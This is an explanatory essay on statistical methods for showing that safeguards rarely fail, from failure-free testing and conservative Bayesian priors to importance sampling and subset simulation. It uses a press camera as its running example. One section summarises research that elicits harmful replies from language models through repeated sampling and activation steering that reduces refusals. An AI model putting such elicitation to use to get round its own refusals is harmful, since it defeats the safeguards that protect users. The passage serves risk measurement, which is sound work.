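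where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the result down to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin of four.

Pai acknowledges that successive video images of the same sign are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is still acceptable for setting the requirement, because random misses lie between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong. This argument is weak, because a detector could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and never miss any other sign. Its miss rate of 0.1 per image would meet the requirement for single images, but it would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

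To guard against this, Pai keeps the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for whole signs as a separate requirement and insists that the detector be verified on realistic sequences, in which the images depend on each other. Each test is then one approach to a sign. For the press, it is one entry of a hand, filmed from start to finish. A thousand images from 50 entries are much closer to 50 tests than to 1,000.

### Errors by the failure judge

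If the failure judge misses a fifth of the true failures, a detector that fails on 1% of demands appears to fail on 0.8%. More testing makes that estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

A judge can also reject correct outputs. If *p* is the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the judge passes and *f* the share of correct outputs that it rejects, the reported rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

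If the true failure rate (*p*) is 1%, and the judge misses 20% of failures (*m*) and wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct outputs (*f*), the reported failure rate is 1.3%. False rejections matter more as failures become rarer. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly rejects one correct output in 1,000, the reported rate is about 11 times the true rate.

False rejections are fairly easy to correct, since an expert can recheck the few outputs that the judge rejected. The failures it passed are harder to find. In the example with a true rate of 1% and no false rejections, only about one in 500 passed outputs is a failure, so an expert who rechecks 500 of them will find one on average, which is far too few to estimate *m*.

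A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhao warns that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and cites a study in which people overlooked language models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. A person reviewing the press images may also miss a dark glove in a picture that is too dark for the detector. A staged test avoids this problem because the tester knows when the dummy hand was in the opening.

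The assessor should also record the judge's version separately from the detector's. Otherwise, a stricter scoring rule could look like a decline in the detector's reliability.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

"Easy" and "hard" are coarse groups, and the miss rate may vary a lot within each. Dong and colleagues take the same weighted sum much further by dividing the whole input space into small cells:

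λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the overall probability of a misclassification, Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the misclassification rate inside that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two known examples with different correct labels, so that each cell should have only one correct answer.
2. Estimate how much use falls in each cell by smoothing over a sample of operational data.
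3. Draw random inputs inside each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add the results and combine the uncertainties.

In one demonstration, a classifier sorted points in a square into two classes. Dividing the square into 250 × 250 cells gave an estimated error rate of 0.49%. Giving every cell equal weight lowered the estimate to 0.30%, because the classifier made most of its errors near the border between the classes, where the points were also densest.

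The 0.49% warrants caution because the classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, more than three times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness to small changes in its inputs. But they assume that their data follow the pattern of use, and if the test points do too, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity as the 0.49%.

The way the method handles cells with no labelled data may explain part of the difference. In these cells, it uses the classifier's own majority vote as the correct answer. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there.

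The published upper bound of 0.4899% also looks too tight, given an estimate of 0.4891%. If the reported variance is correct, the published formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88%.

A more basic difficulty is that images have too many dimensions for the method to divide into cells. With ten divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional space has 100 cells and a ten-dimensional space has ten billion. A 256 × 256-pixel colour image has 196,608 dimensions. For images from an underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress each image into eight numbers. They estimated the pattern of use in that smaller space, then tested the classifier on a random sample of small regions around the reconstructed images.

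This makes the calculation feasible but adds assumptions. The stated uncertainty covers only the choice of regions, not errors in the estimated pattern of use or in each region's failure rate. The compression also blurs the background, which in the press might contain the glare that makes a glove hard to see.

### Pooling related tasks for language models

Distance between inputs is a poor guide for text, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks by subject instead. Its method, HIP-LLM, divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain and combines the rates according to how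 often the user needs each kind of task.

Subdomains in the same domain share information, which helps when one of them has few tests. In simplified form, if the model succeeds on *C* of *N* tasks in a subdomain, the estimated success rate is

(*C* + μν) / (*N* + ν)

where μ is the success rate expected for the domain and ν is the number of tests that this expectation is worth. The full method treats μ and ν as uncertain and updates them with results from the whole domain. The assessor gives ranges for these prior beliefs instead of single values, so the result is also a range.

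For example, an assessor might expect a success rate between 80% and 90% and give this belief the weight of 30 to 100 tests. If the model then succeeds on seven of ten tasks, the simplified formula gives a range of 78% to 88%. If it succeeds on 700 of 1,000, the range is 70% to 72%. After only ten tests, the estimate depends mostly on the prior belief, which is risky if the subdomain is unusually difficult. The two reading-comprehension sets on which GPT-4o scored very differently belonged to the same domain, so with few tests, pooling could have hidden the weaker result.

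The effect of the mix depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 90% and 84% on those two sets. Raising the share of the harder set from 10% to 90% increases Sonnet's failure rate from about 11% to 15% but roughly triples GPT-4o's.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they weighted the tasks by the sizes of the benchmark datasets, giving coding 15% and reasoning 85%. They acknowledge that these weights are a stand-in. Their ranking of the models is also doubtful. They rank GPT-4o second, but with these weights, the scores in their table give it about 68% and the other three models about 80% each.

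HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. This assumption suits a safeguard that judges each request separately, but not a long conversation or an agent that uses tools, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

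## What tests without failures can show

A safeguard good enough to be tested less often will usually complete its acceptance test without a failure. Dividing zero failures by the number of demands gives an estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero, which is not useful in a risk calculation. An assessor can still calculate how high the pfd could be before a test without failures would be unlikely.

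### Counting failure-free demands

If a safeguard has a pfd of *p* and the demands are independent, it handles *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean test gives confidence *C* that the pfd is below *p* if a safeguard with that pfd would have failed at least once with probability *C* or more:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is about 3/*p* demands at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%.

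| Upper bound on the pfd | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the press camera's pfd is below 2% requires only 149 hand entries without a failure. Each tenfold reduction in that limit requires ten times as many.

The difference between the last two rows mattered at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the plant's designers first required a pfd of 10⁻⁴ from the software that shuts the reactor down. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a simpler hardware protection system, and a review found that 10⁻³ would be enough for the software,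 partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hardware. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and an analysis of the code. Extensive testing on representative demands supported 10⁻³ with high confidence only after the reactor was licensed.

The count assumes that the test demands follow the operational profile and that the failure judge makes no mistakes. Bishop and colleagues point out that no assessor can be certain of either. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that both assumptions hold and claims nothing if they don't. If the assessor treats confidence as a probability, 4,603 demands without a failure give about 94% confidence, instead of 99%, that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³. More testing of the same kind cannot raise that confidence above 95%.

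### The cost of one failure

If the test plan allows one failure, 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ takes 6,636 demands instead of 4,603. The assessor has to choose the plan before testing starts. An assessor who plans for 4,603 demands without a failure, but extends the test to 6,636 after seeing one, gives a bad safeguard a second chance to pass. A safeguard with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would pass this extended test 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

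A failure adds more to the testing required if the claim is about how the safeguard will do on its next demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures for an assessor who starts out thinking every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 4,602 demands without a failure, this assessor can give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. Reaching the same probability takes 9,229 demands in total if one of them failed, and 13,855 if two did. The first failure roughly doubles the requirement because the assessor's average pfd after *r* failures in *n* demands is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

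Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is stricter than restarting the count from zero. If demand 3,000 fails, the stricter approach requires 6,229 more demands, compared with 4,602 after restarting.

But keeping the record also credits the retrained detector with the 2,999 earlier successes, which is hard to justify. An assessor could discard those successes and still ask for more than 4,602 new demands, because the failure is also evidence about how well the maker trains and checks its models.

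### Why very low rates are out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of arithmetic to aircraft. Its target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

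Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and fix. They fitted one such model to data from six experimental programs and estimated how long it would take to find enough faults that, once these were fixed, the model would predict the target failure rate. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the model held that far beyond the data.

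They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover the required number of inputs in 16 days. The press camera's software can also be tested faster than it is used. At a tenth of a second each, a computer can replay 46,050 recorded entries in 77 minutes, so the maker could repeat the test for every release. But at 200 entries a day, the workshop would need 230 days to record that many. The recordings also become less useful as a test once the maker retrains the model on the misses, because a later release may pass them without having improved on anything else.

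In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Bayesian statistics treats the unknown failure rate as something about which an observer has degrees of belief, and updates them as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, the chance that a program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

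*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running for another 10 hours without one, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure before giving the program a 50% chance of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could make up the difference. A good development process is weaker evidence than its users tend to think. If a method has produced an adequate program ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next program an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of being adequate, and only if it resembles the other ten. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. They concluded that the evidence is too scarce for better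 statistics to solve the problem. One alternative is to design the plant so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable, which is roughly what happened at Sizewell B.

The best-known calculation of this kind is a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a point of comparison. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% lower rate would take about 5 billion miles, over which about 43 fatalities would be expected.

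By 2020, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Even without a death, that would only have shown that their fatality rate was less than about 14 times the human rate. Showing that it was no higher than the human rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. At 50,000 miles per car per year, a test fleet of 100 cars would need 55 years to drive that far, while a commercial service with 5,000 cars would need 13 months. Claims about more common events take far fewer miles to test. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show that the cars do no worse. These results are valid only if the cars' failure rate stayed the same throughout, but manufacturers update the software while the miles accumulate.

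### Starting from a partial belief

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, object that these calculations describe an assessor who knows nothing about the system. By the time a safety system reaches its final tests, engineers have reviewed and analysed it and have some confidence that it contains few or no critical faults. A Bayesian assessor can express this confidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible pfds before the test.

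A complete prior requires far more detail than anyone knows. An assessor may have grounds for being 90% sure that the pfd is below some figure, but not for choosing the exact shape of a probability curve from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues warn that people choose a curve because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so bring in assumptions they cannot defend. When a test has produced no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

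In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of choosing a whole prior curve. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic result after the test.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program's pfd is zero and has no opinion about the other 10%. Before any test, the worst possibility is that this 10% belongs to a program that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 10%. The first success rules that out. After 10,000 clean demands, a pfd of one in 100 is no longer a serious worry either, because such a program would almost certainly have failed by now. A pfd of one in a billion would fit the results but do little harm. The most damaging pfd lies in between, at about 1/*n*. If *z* is the pfd on which the 10% sits, the chance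 of failure on the next demand is

0.1 · *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − *z*)ⁿ]

For *n* = 10,000, the chance of failure on the next demand is highest when *z* is 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that probability of failure on demand (pfd) would pass the test with probability 0.354. Passing reduces the doubt from 10% to 0.0354/0.9354, or 3.8%, so the chance of failure on the next demand is 3.8% of 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who thought all pfds equally likely before the test would get 1/10,002, or about 10⁻⁴, which is 25 times higher.

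This least favourable prior puts all its probability on two points, zero and *z*, which nobody would offer as a realistic description of their beliefs. Spreading the 10% over several pfds would move some of it to values that make the result less unfavourable. The assessor may also give probabilities for several ranges of pfd. Salako and Muhammad prove that, for any prior, there is one with a single well-chosen point in each range that gives the same answer, so it is enough to search among priors of that form.

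### How much of the result comes from the prior

Repeating the calculation with other degrees of belief shows how much depends on the 90%:

| Prior belief that the pfd is zero | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, after 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Raising the belief from 90% to 99% improves the result as much as running about 106,000 demands instead of 10,000. An assessor can revise the belief in a meeting, but running the extra demands may take years.

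Zhao and colleagues found the same thing for cars. They suppose that an assessor has some confidence, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. If this confidence is 90%, the assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human. If it is 10%, the assessor needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. The 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and would raise it to just 19% if it started at 10%.

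An assessor who cannot believe in a pfd of zero may still be 90% sure that it is below some small figure *y*. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is then approximately

*y* + 0.039/*n*

which fits the values that Bishop and colleagues tabulate. However many clean demands follow, the result never drops below *y*, because the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly there. If *y* is 10⁻³, the result after 10,000 clean demands is still just over 10⁻³, even though simple counting would give 99% confidence in a pfd below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues accept that this is more pessimistic than a real expert would be. The method is worth using only if the assessor can defend a belief considerably stronger than the claim.

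### Defending a strong belief about a learned system

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a program has a fair chance of being completely correct than saying that it is too complex to be correct but probably fails extremely rarely. An expert might make the first claim about a program that does a simple job, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification.

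The first statement could apply to the controller of the press's light curtain, which has a simple job, but probably not to the camera's classifier. An engineer needs a specification to prove a program correct, and nobody can write down exactly which images contain a hand. Tests of image classifiers also commonly find misses, and a single miss on a realistic demand disproves a pfd of zero. The statement is more plausible for a small network with a few numerical inputs, if engineers can define the correct output for every combination of inputs. However, few people would train a network for a job whose rule they could write down.

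The belief that the pfd is tiny also needs evidence. Being 90% sure of a pfd below 10⁻⁵ from tests alone would take about 230,000 demands without a failure, so an assessor who starts a test of 10,000 demands with this belief is relying on 23 times as much evidence as the test will add. If that evidence is the maker's record, Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires eight out of eight similar classifiers to have met the same target, and someone would have to show that each of them did. Experts' intuition is a poor substitute, because people are bad at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

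Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source for a strong belief. In their example, the belief is about the whole car and rests on separate safety systems that do not learn. If such a system only has to stop the car, engineers may be able to verify it by conventional means. For the press, this would support a strong belief about the light curtain, and perhaps about the press as a whole, but not about the camera. Whether near-certainty about one channel can support a claim about both depends on how likely they are to fail together.

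Even for a conventional system, the risk may be higher than the safety claim states, because the claim may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, as claimed, and that the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model, with no other knowledge, then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the 10% of models for which the claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, argue that the chance that a claim is wrong accounts for most of the risk in early operation, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the claim was wrong.

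They recommend adding a fall-back claim, a weaker claim that would still hold if the main claim failed. Suppose the assessor is certain that even a bad model has an accident on at most one flight in 100. The worst-case risk on the first flight is then about one in 1,000, compared with one in ten if a bad model might always crash. The advantage lasts for about 100 accident-free flights, after which the flight record alone makes an accident rate above one in 100 implausible. After 1,000 accident-free flights, the worst-case risk is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ with or without the fall-back claim, which is about 400 times the accident rate in the main claim.

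Fall-back claims suit learned systems better than claims of perfection, because ordinary tests can support them. For example, after 299 entries without a miss, the press's owner could be 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than 1% of hands. The owner should not also count those entries as experience gained in use.

### Predicting a long run of demands

An operator may want to know whether the safeguard will work every time for the next ten years, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand doesn't fully answer that question. Bishop and colleagues warned in 2011 that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another, so the worst case must be worked out separately for each. They left the operator's question open at the time.

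Salako and Muhammad have now solved it in closed form, for any number of past failures and any number of ranges for the prior. In the simplest case, the assessor gives probability *a* to a pfd of zero, has no opinion about the rest and has seen *n* clean demands. The lowest possible chance φ that the next *m* demands all succeed satisfies two equations:

φ = (1 − *z*)ᵐ · (*n* + *m*)/*n*

φ = [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

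Here *z* is again the most damaging pfd. With *a* = 0.9 and 10,000 clean demands, the results are:

| | Next 10,000 demands all succeed | Next 100,000 demands all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All pfds equally likely beforehand | 50% | 9% |
| Applying 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to every demand | 96.1% | 67.5% |
| Worst case for the whole run | 97.4% | 92.7% |

The middle row is the shortcut that Bishop and colleagues advised against. It is conservative, but over a long run it ignores much of what the assessor believes. The assessor is at least 90% sure that the program has no faults, and a program without faults will survive any number of demands. The worst-case probability of surviving the whole run therefore never drops below 90%.

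Bloomfield and Rushby's best-known figure depends mostly on the assessor's confidence before testing. They say that an assessor who starts out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees *n* hours without a failure, can expect another 10*n* failure-free hours. If we treat each hour as a demand, the closed form gives at least a 96% chance of that, compared with 9% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, but the assessor would already have put the chance at 95% before the test began.

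The 2025 results are less favourable once a failure has occurred, because the failure disproves any belief that the pfd is zero. If that was the assessor's only stated belief, the worst-case chance of future success is zero, however many demands the system has handled correctly. To avoid this, the assessor must have given probabilities for at least three ranges of pfd, backed by evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect. An assessor of a learned system would need to state beliefs in this form, because occasional failures are normal in such systems.

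Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the required testing depends on assuming that all pfds are equally likely. They kept only three facts from that assumption, the probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Supporting the earlier claim about the next 46 demands then took 46,861 demands without failure instead of 4,602. With one failure, it took 52,320 demands instead of 9,229. In the case without failures, about 42,000 more demands were needed because the smooth curve within each range was no longer assumed.

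All these figures depend on the assumptions that every demand has the same chance of failure and that no outcome affects another. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from these assumptions can change the results considerably, so the methods for changing conditions are needed when the assumptions don't hold.

### Confidence and belief

A frequentist who reports 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ means that a safeguard with a pfd of 10⁻³ or higher would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the test. A Bayesian who reports 99% confidence means that there is a 1% chance that this safeguard's pfd is 10⁻³ or higher.

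The difference matters when good releases are rare. Suppose that of 1,000 releases submitted for testing, ten have a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and 990 have one of 10⁻³. Each release faces 4,603 demands. About ten of the bad releases pass by luck, along with nine or ten of the good ones. About half the accepted releases are therefore bad, even though the test rejects 99% of bad releases.

Bayesians object that the frequentist figure leaves out what is known about the releases and is not what an operator wants to know. An analyst also cannot use it as a probability of failure in a plant's risk model. Frequentists can reply that the 1% holds whatever anybody believes. An operator who wants fewer tests has an interest in believing that the safeguard is good, and a test plan fixed in advance does not depend on that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of this objection by removing the assumptions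 that the assessor did not state, but it cannot show whether the stated 90% should have been 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach but observed that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong. An assessor who thinks all pfds equally likely needs 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. The choice matters most where someone claims strong prior knowledge, and that claim is the hardest to support for a learned system. An assessor of the press camera would do better to plan the test by simple counting and then show the worst-case results for several prior beliefs, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. If the camera is acceptable only with a prior belief of 90%, the regulator will know to question that belief.

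## Estimating rare failures by directed sampling and extrapolation

An assessor who relies on simple counting needs about 30,000 demands without a failure to be 95% confident that a pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Most of those demands are easy and reveal little. The assessor can use fewer by testing more often where failures are likely and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, or by measuring how close the safeguard comes to failing and extrapolating. Both approaches replace some of the testing with assumptions that the assessor has to defend.

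### Weighting the results of a directed test

In importance sampling, the tester draws demands from a distribution *q* that favours likely failures, instead of from the operational profile P. Each failure counts with a weight of P(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so the estimate from *n* tests is

(1/*n*) Σ F(*xᵢ*) · P(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

If a demand comes up ten times as often in the test as in real use, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate equals the pfd on average, as long as *q* can produce every demand on which the safeguard fails in use.

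For the press camera, 95% of entries are easy and 5% are hard, and the detector misses 0.1% and 18.1% of them, or 1% overall. Suppose the tester draws half the tests from each group. An easy miss then has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and a hard miss a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The average result is still

0.5 · 0.001 · 1.9 + 0.5 · 0.181 · 0.1 = 0.01

The advantage is a smaller variance, which measures how much the results scatter by chance. An ordinary test has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A directed test has a variance of

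0.5 · 0.001 · 1.9² + 0.5 · 0.181 · 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0026

The tester therefore needs about a quarter as many tests for the same precision. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, that means 2,600 entries instead of 9,900.

Concentrating even more on hard entries would be a mistake. If 95% of the tests used hard entries, each easy miss would count 19 times, and the variance would rise to 0.018, nearly twice that of ordinary testing.

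As Zhao points out, the same tests can also help the developers find faults.

### Wrong weights and missing failures

The weights come from the operational profile, and the test results cannot show whether that profile is right. If hard entries actually make up 10% of use, twice the assumed share, the true miss rate is 1.9%. But 10,000 directed tests would still give an estimate of about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 1.1%. More tests would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 1%.

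Leaving one kind of failure out of the sample has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of entries involve a wet glove and the detector misses half of these, while still missing 1% of the rest. The true miss rate is 1.49%, but a tester who never draws a wet glove will still estimate about 1%.

The estimate can be almost as misleading if the tester draws wet gloves extremely rarely. If wet gloves make up one test in 100,000, each wet-glove test has a weight of 1,000. A run of 10,000 tests then has a 95% chance of containing no wet-glove miss, in which case the estimate is again about 1%. In most of the remaining runs, a single wet-glove miss adds ten percentage points. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but an assessor who does only one run will probably get a figure that is a third too low.

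A sensible precaution is to draw some of the tests from the operational profile. If 2,000 of the 10,000 entries are ordinary, about 20 will involve wet gloves, and no weight can exceed five. This matters especially after an update, because a *q* chosen for the old release's failures may be a poor choice for the new one's.

### Harmful replies from language models

Language models are unusually well suited to importance sampling because a tester with access to the model can calculate the probability of any reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request thousands of times may eventually comply.

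Researchers sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled words randomly, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts.

For the directed test, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They sampled replies from the altered model and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

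The evidence is weaker for the rarest harmful replies. A probability of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to one harmful reply among the 10,000 ordinary samples, and the 95% interval for that result runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out every request for which ordinary sampling found no harmful reply. A language model judged which replies were harmful, so its mistakes affect both sets of estimates.

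An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Phi-4's estimated probability of replying harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobia was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, but it was 0.19 for the worst of 25 rewordings. The assessor still needs an operational profile of requests.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Subset simulation estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The tester needs a score for how close each demand came to failure, such as the detector's highest confidence that it saw a hand during an entry. If F₁, F₂ and so on are events increasingly close to failure, and the last of them, Fₖ, is failure itself, then

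P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₖ | Fₖ₋₁)

For a simulated version of the press, the procedure might be:

1. Simulate 1,000 entries from the operational profile and keep the 100 with the lowest confidence.
2. Copy these and vary them slightly, for example by darkening the glove. Accept or reject each change so that the new entries follow the operational profile, restricted to entries at least as close to failure as the 100.
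3. Keep the 100 lowest-scoring entries of the new 1,000, and repeat until the detector misses hands outright.
4. Multiply the fractions kept at each step.

Four steps that each keep a tenth of the entries give a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the samples at each step were independent, these roughly 4,000 entries would give a standard error of about 19% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 entries to match that. The actual reduction in entries is smaller because varied copies resemble each other and so are not independent.

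*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique, multilevel splitting, and describes its use in estimating the reliability of structures. According to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), the method needs only a model that turns inputs into outputs, so a tester can use it on a classifier without knowing how the classifier works inside.

The method depends on a score that shows how close a case is to failure. It would not help with the program that fails only on 29 February, because 28 February is no closer to failure than any other date. The survivors can also all end up near one kind of failure. If the first step keeps only cases with dark gloves, later steps may never reach a separate group of failures caused by reflections. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation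 with importance sampling to handle systems with several such groups.

### Searches that only find failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way to search a simulation for the most likely path to a failure. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves its choices by trial and reward, controls the disturbances in the simulation. The researchers used it to find near mid-air collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A variant searches for paths on which one system fails and another does not, which would suit a comparison between two releases of a classifier.

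The failure probability is the total probability of all failure sequences, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. If that sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total is 10⁻⁹ if it is the only failure sequence, and about 10⁻³ if there are a million equally likely others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate problems.

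| Method | Result | Does it give a failure probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault search | Examples of failures | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | A likely path to failure | No |
| Importance sampling | A weighted failure rate | Yes, if the weights are right and the tests cover every kind of failure |
| Subset simulation | A product of conditional probabilities | Yes, if the steps lead to every kind of failure |

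### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to driving. They simulated traffic using models fitted to recorded human driving, in which a basic automated car crashed about once in six million drives of 400 metres. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while all other traffic behaved normally. Each manoeuvre has a known probability in both the ordinary and the directed simulation, so the weight of a drive is found by dividing the ordinary probability by the directed one at each time step and multiplying the resulting ratios.

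In the directed simulation, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulation. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary simulation and about 91,000 in the directed version, 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The upper end comes from tests of a real car on two tracks with virtual traffic around it, which took 156 and 117 runs instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million. But these tests used simpler traffic models than the main simulations, because the tests would otherwise still have needed about 10,000 loops of the track, which was too many.

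The weighted rates of each crash type in 3.15 million directed drives agreed with the rates in 234 million ordinary simulated drives, within the precision of the estimates. The distributions of impact speed and of near misses also agreed. This is good evidence that the weighting reproduces the results of ordinary simulation. The comparison did not include real crashes, so it cannot detect errors that both sets of drives share, as they would if simulated drivers cut in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do.

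### Comparing simulated and real failures

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain for vehicle tests, distinguishes direct and indirect checks of a simulator. A direct check compares simulated conditions with real ones, which for traffic include crash rates, crash types, severity, near misses, speeds and following distances. An indirect check tests whether the system being evaluated behaves the same way in both. For the press, an assessor could film 200 real entries under glare, recreate them in the simulator, and see whether the detector misses the same ones.

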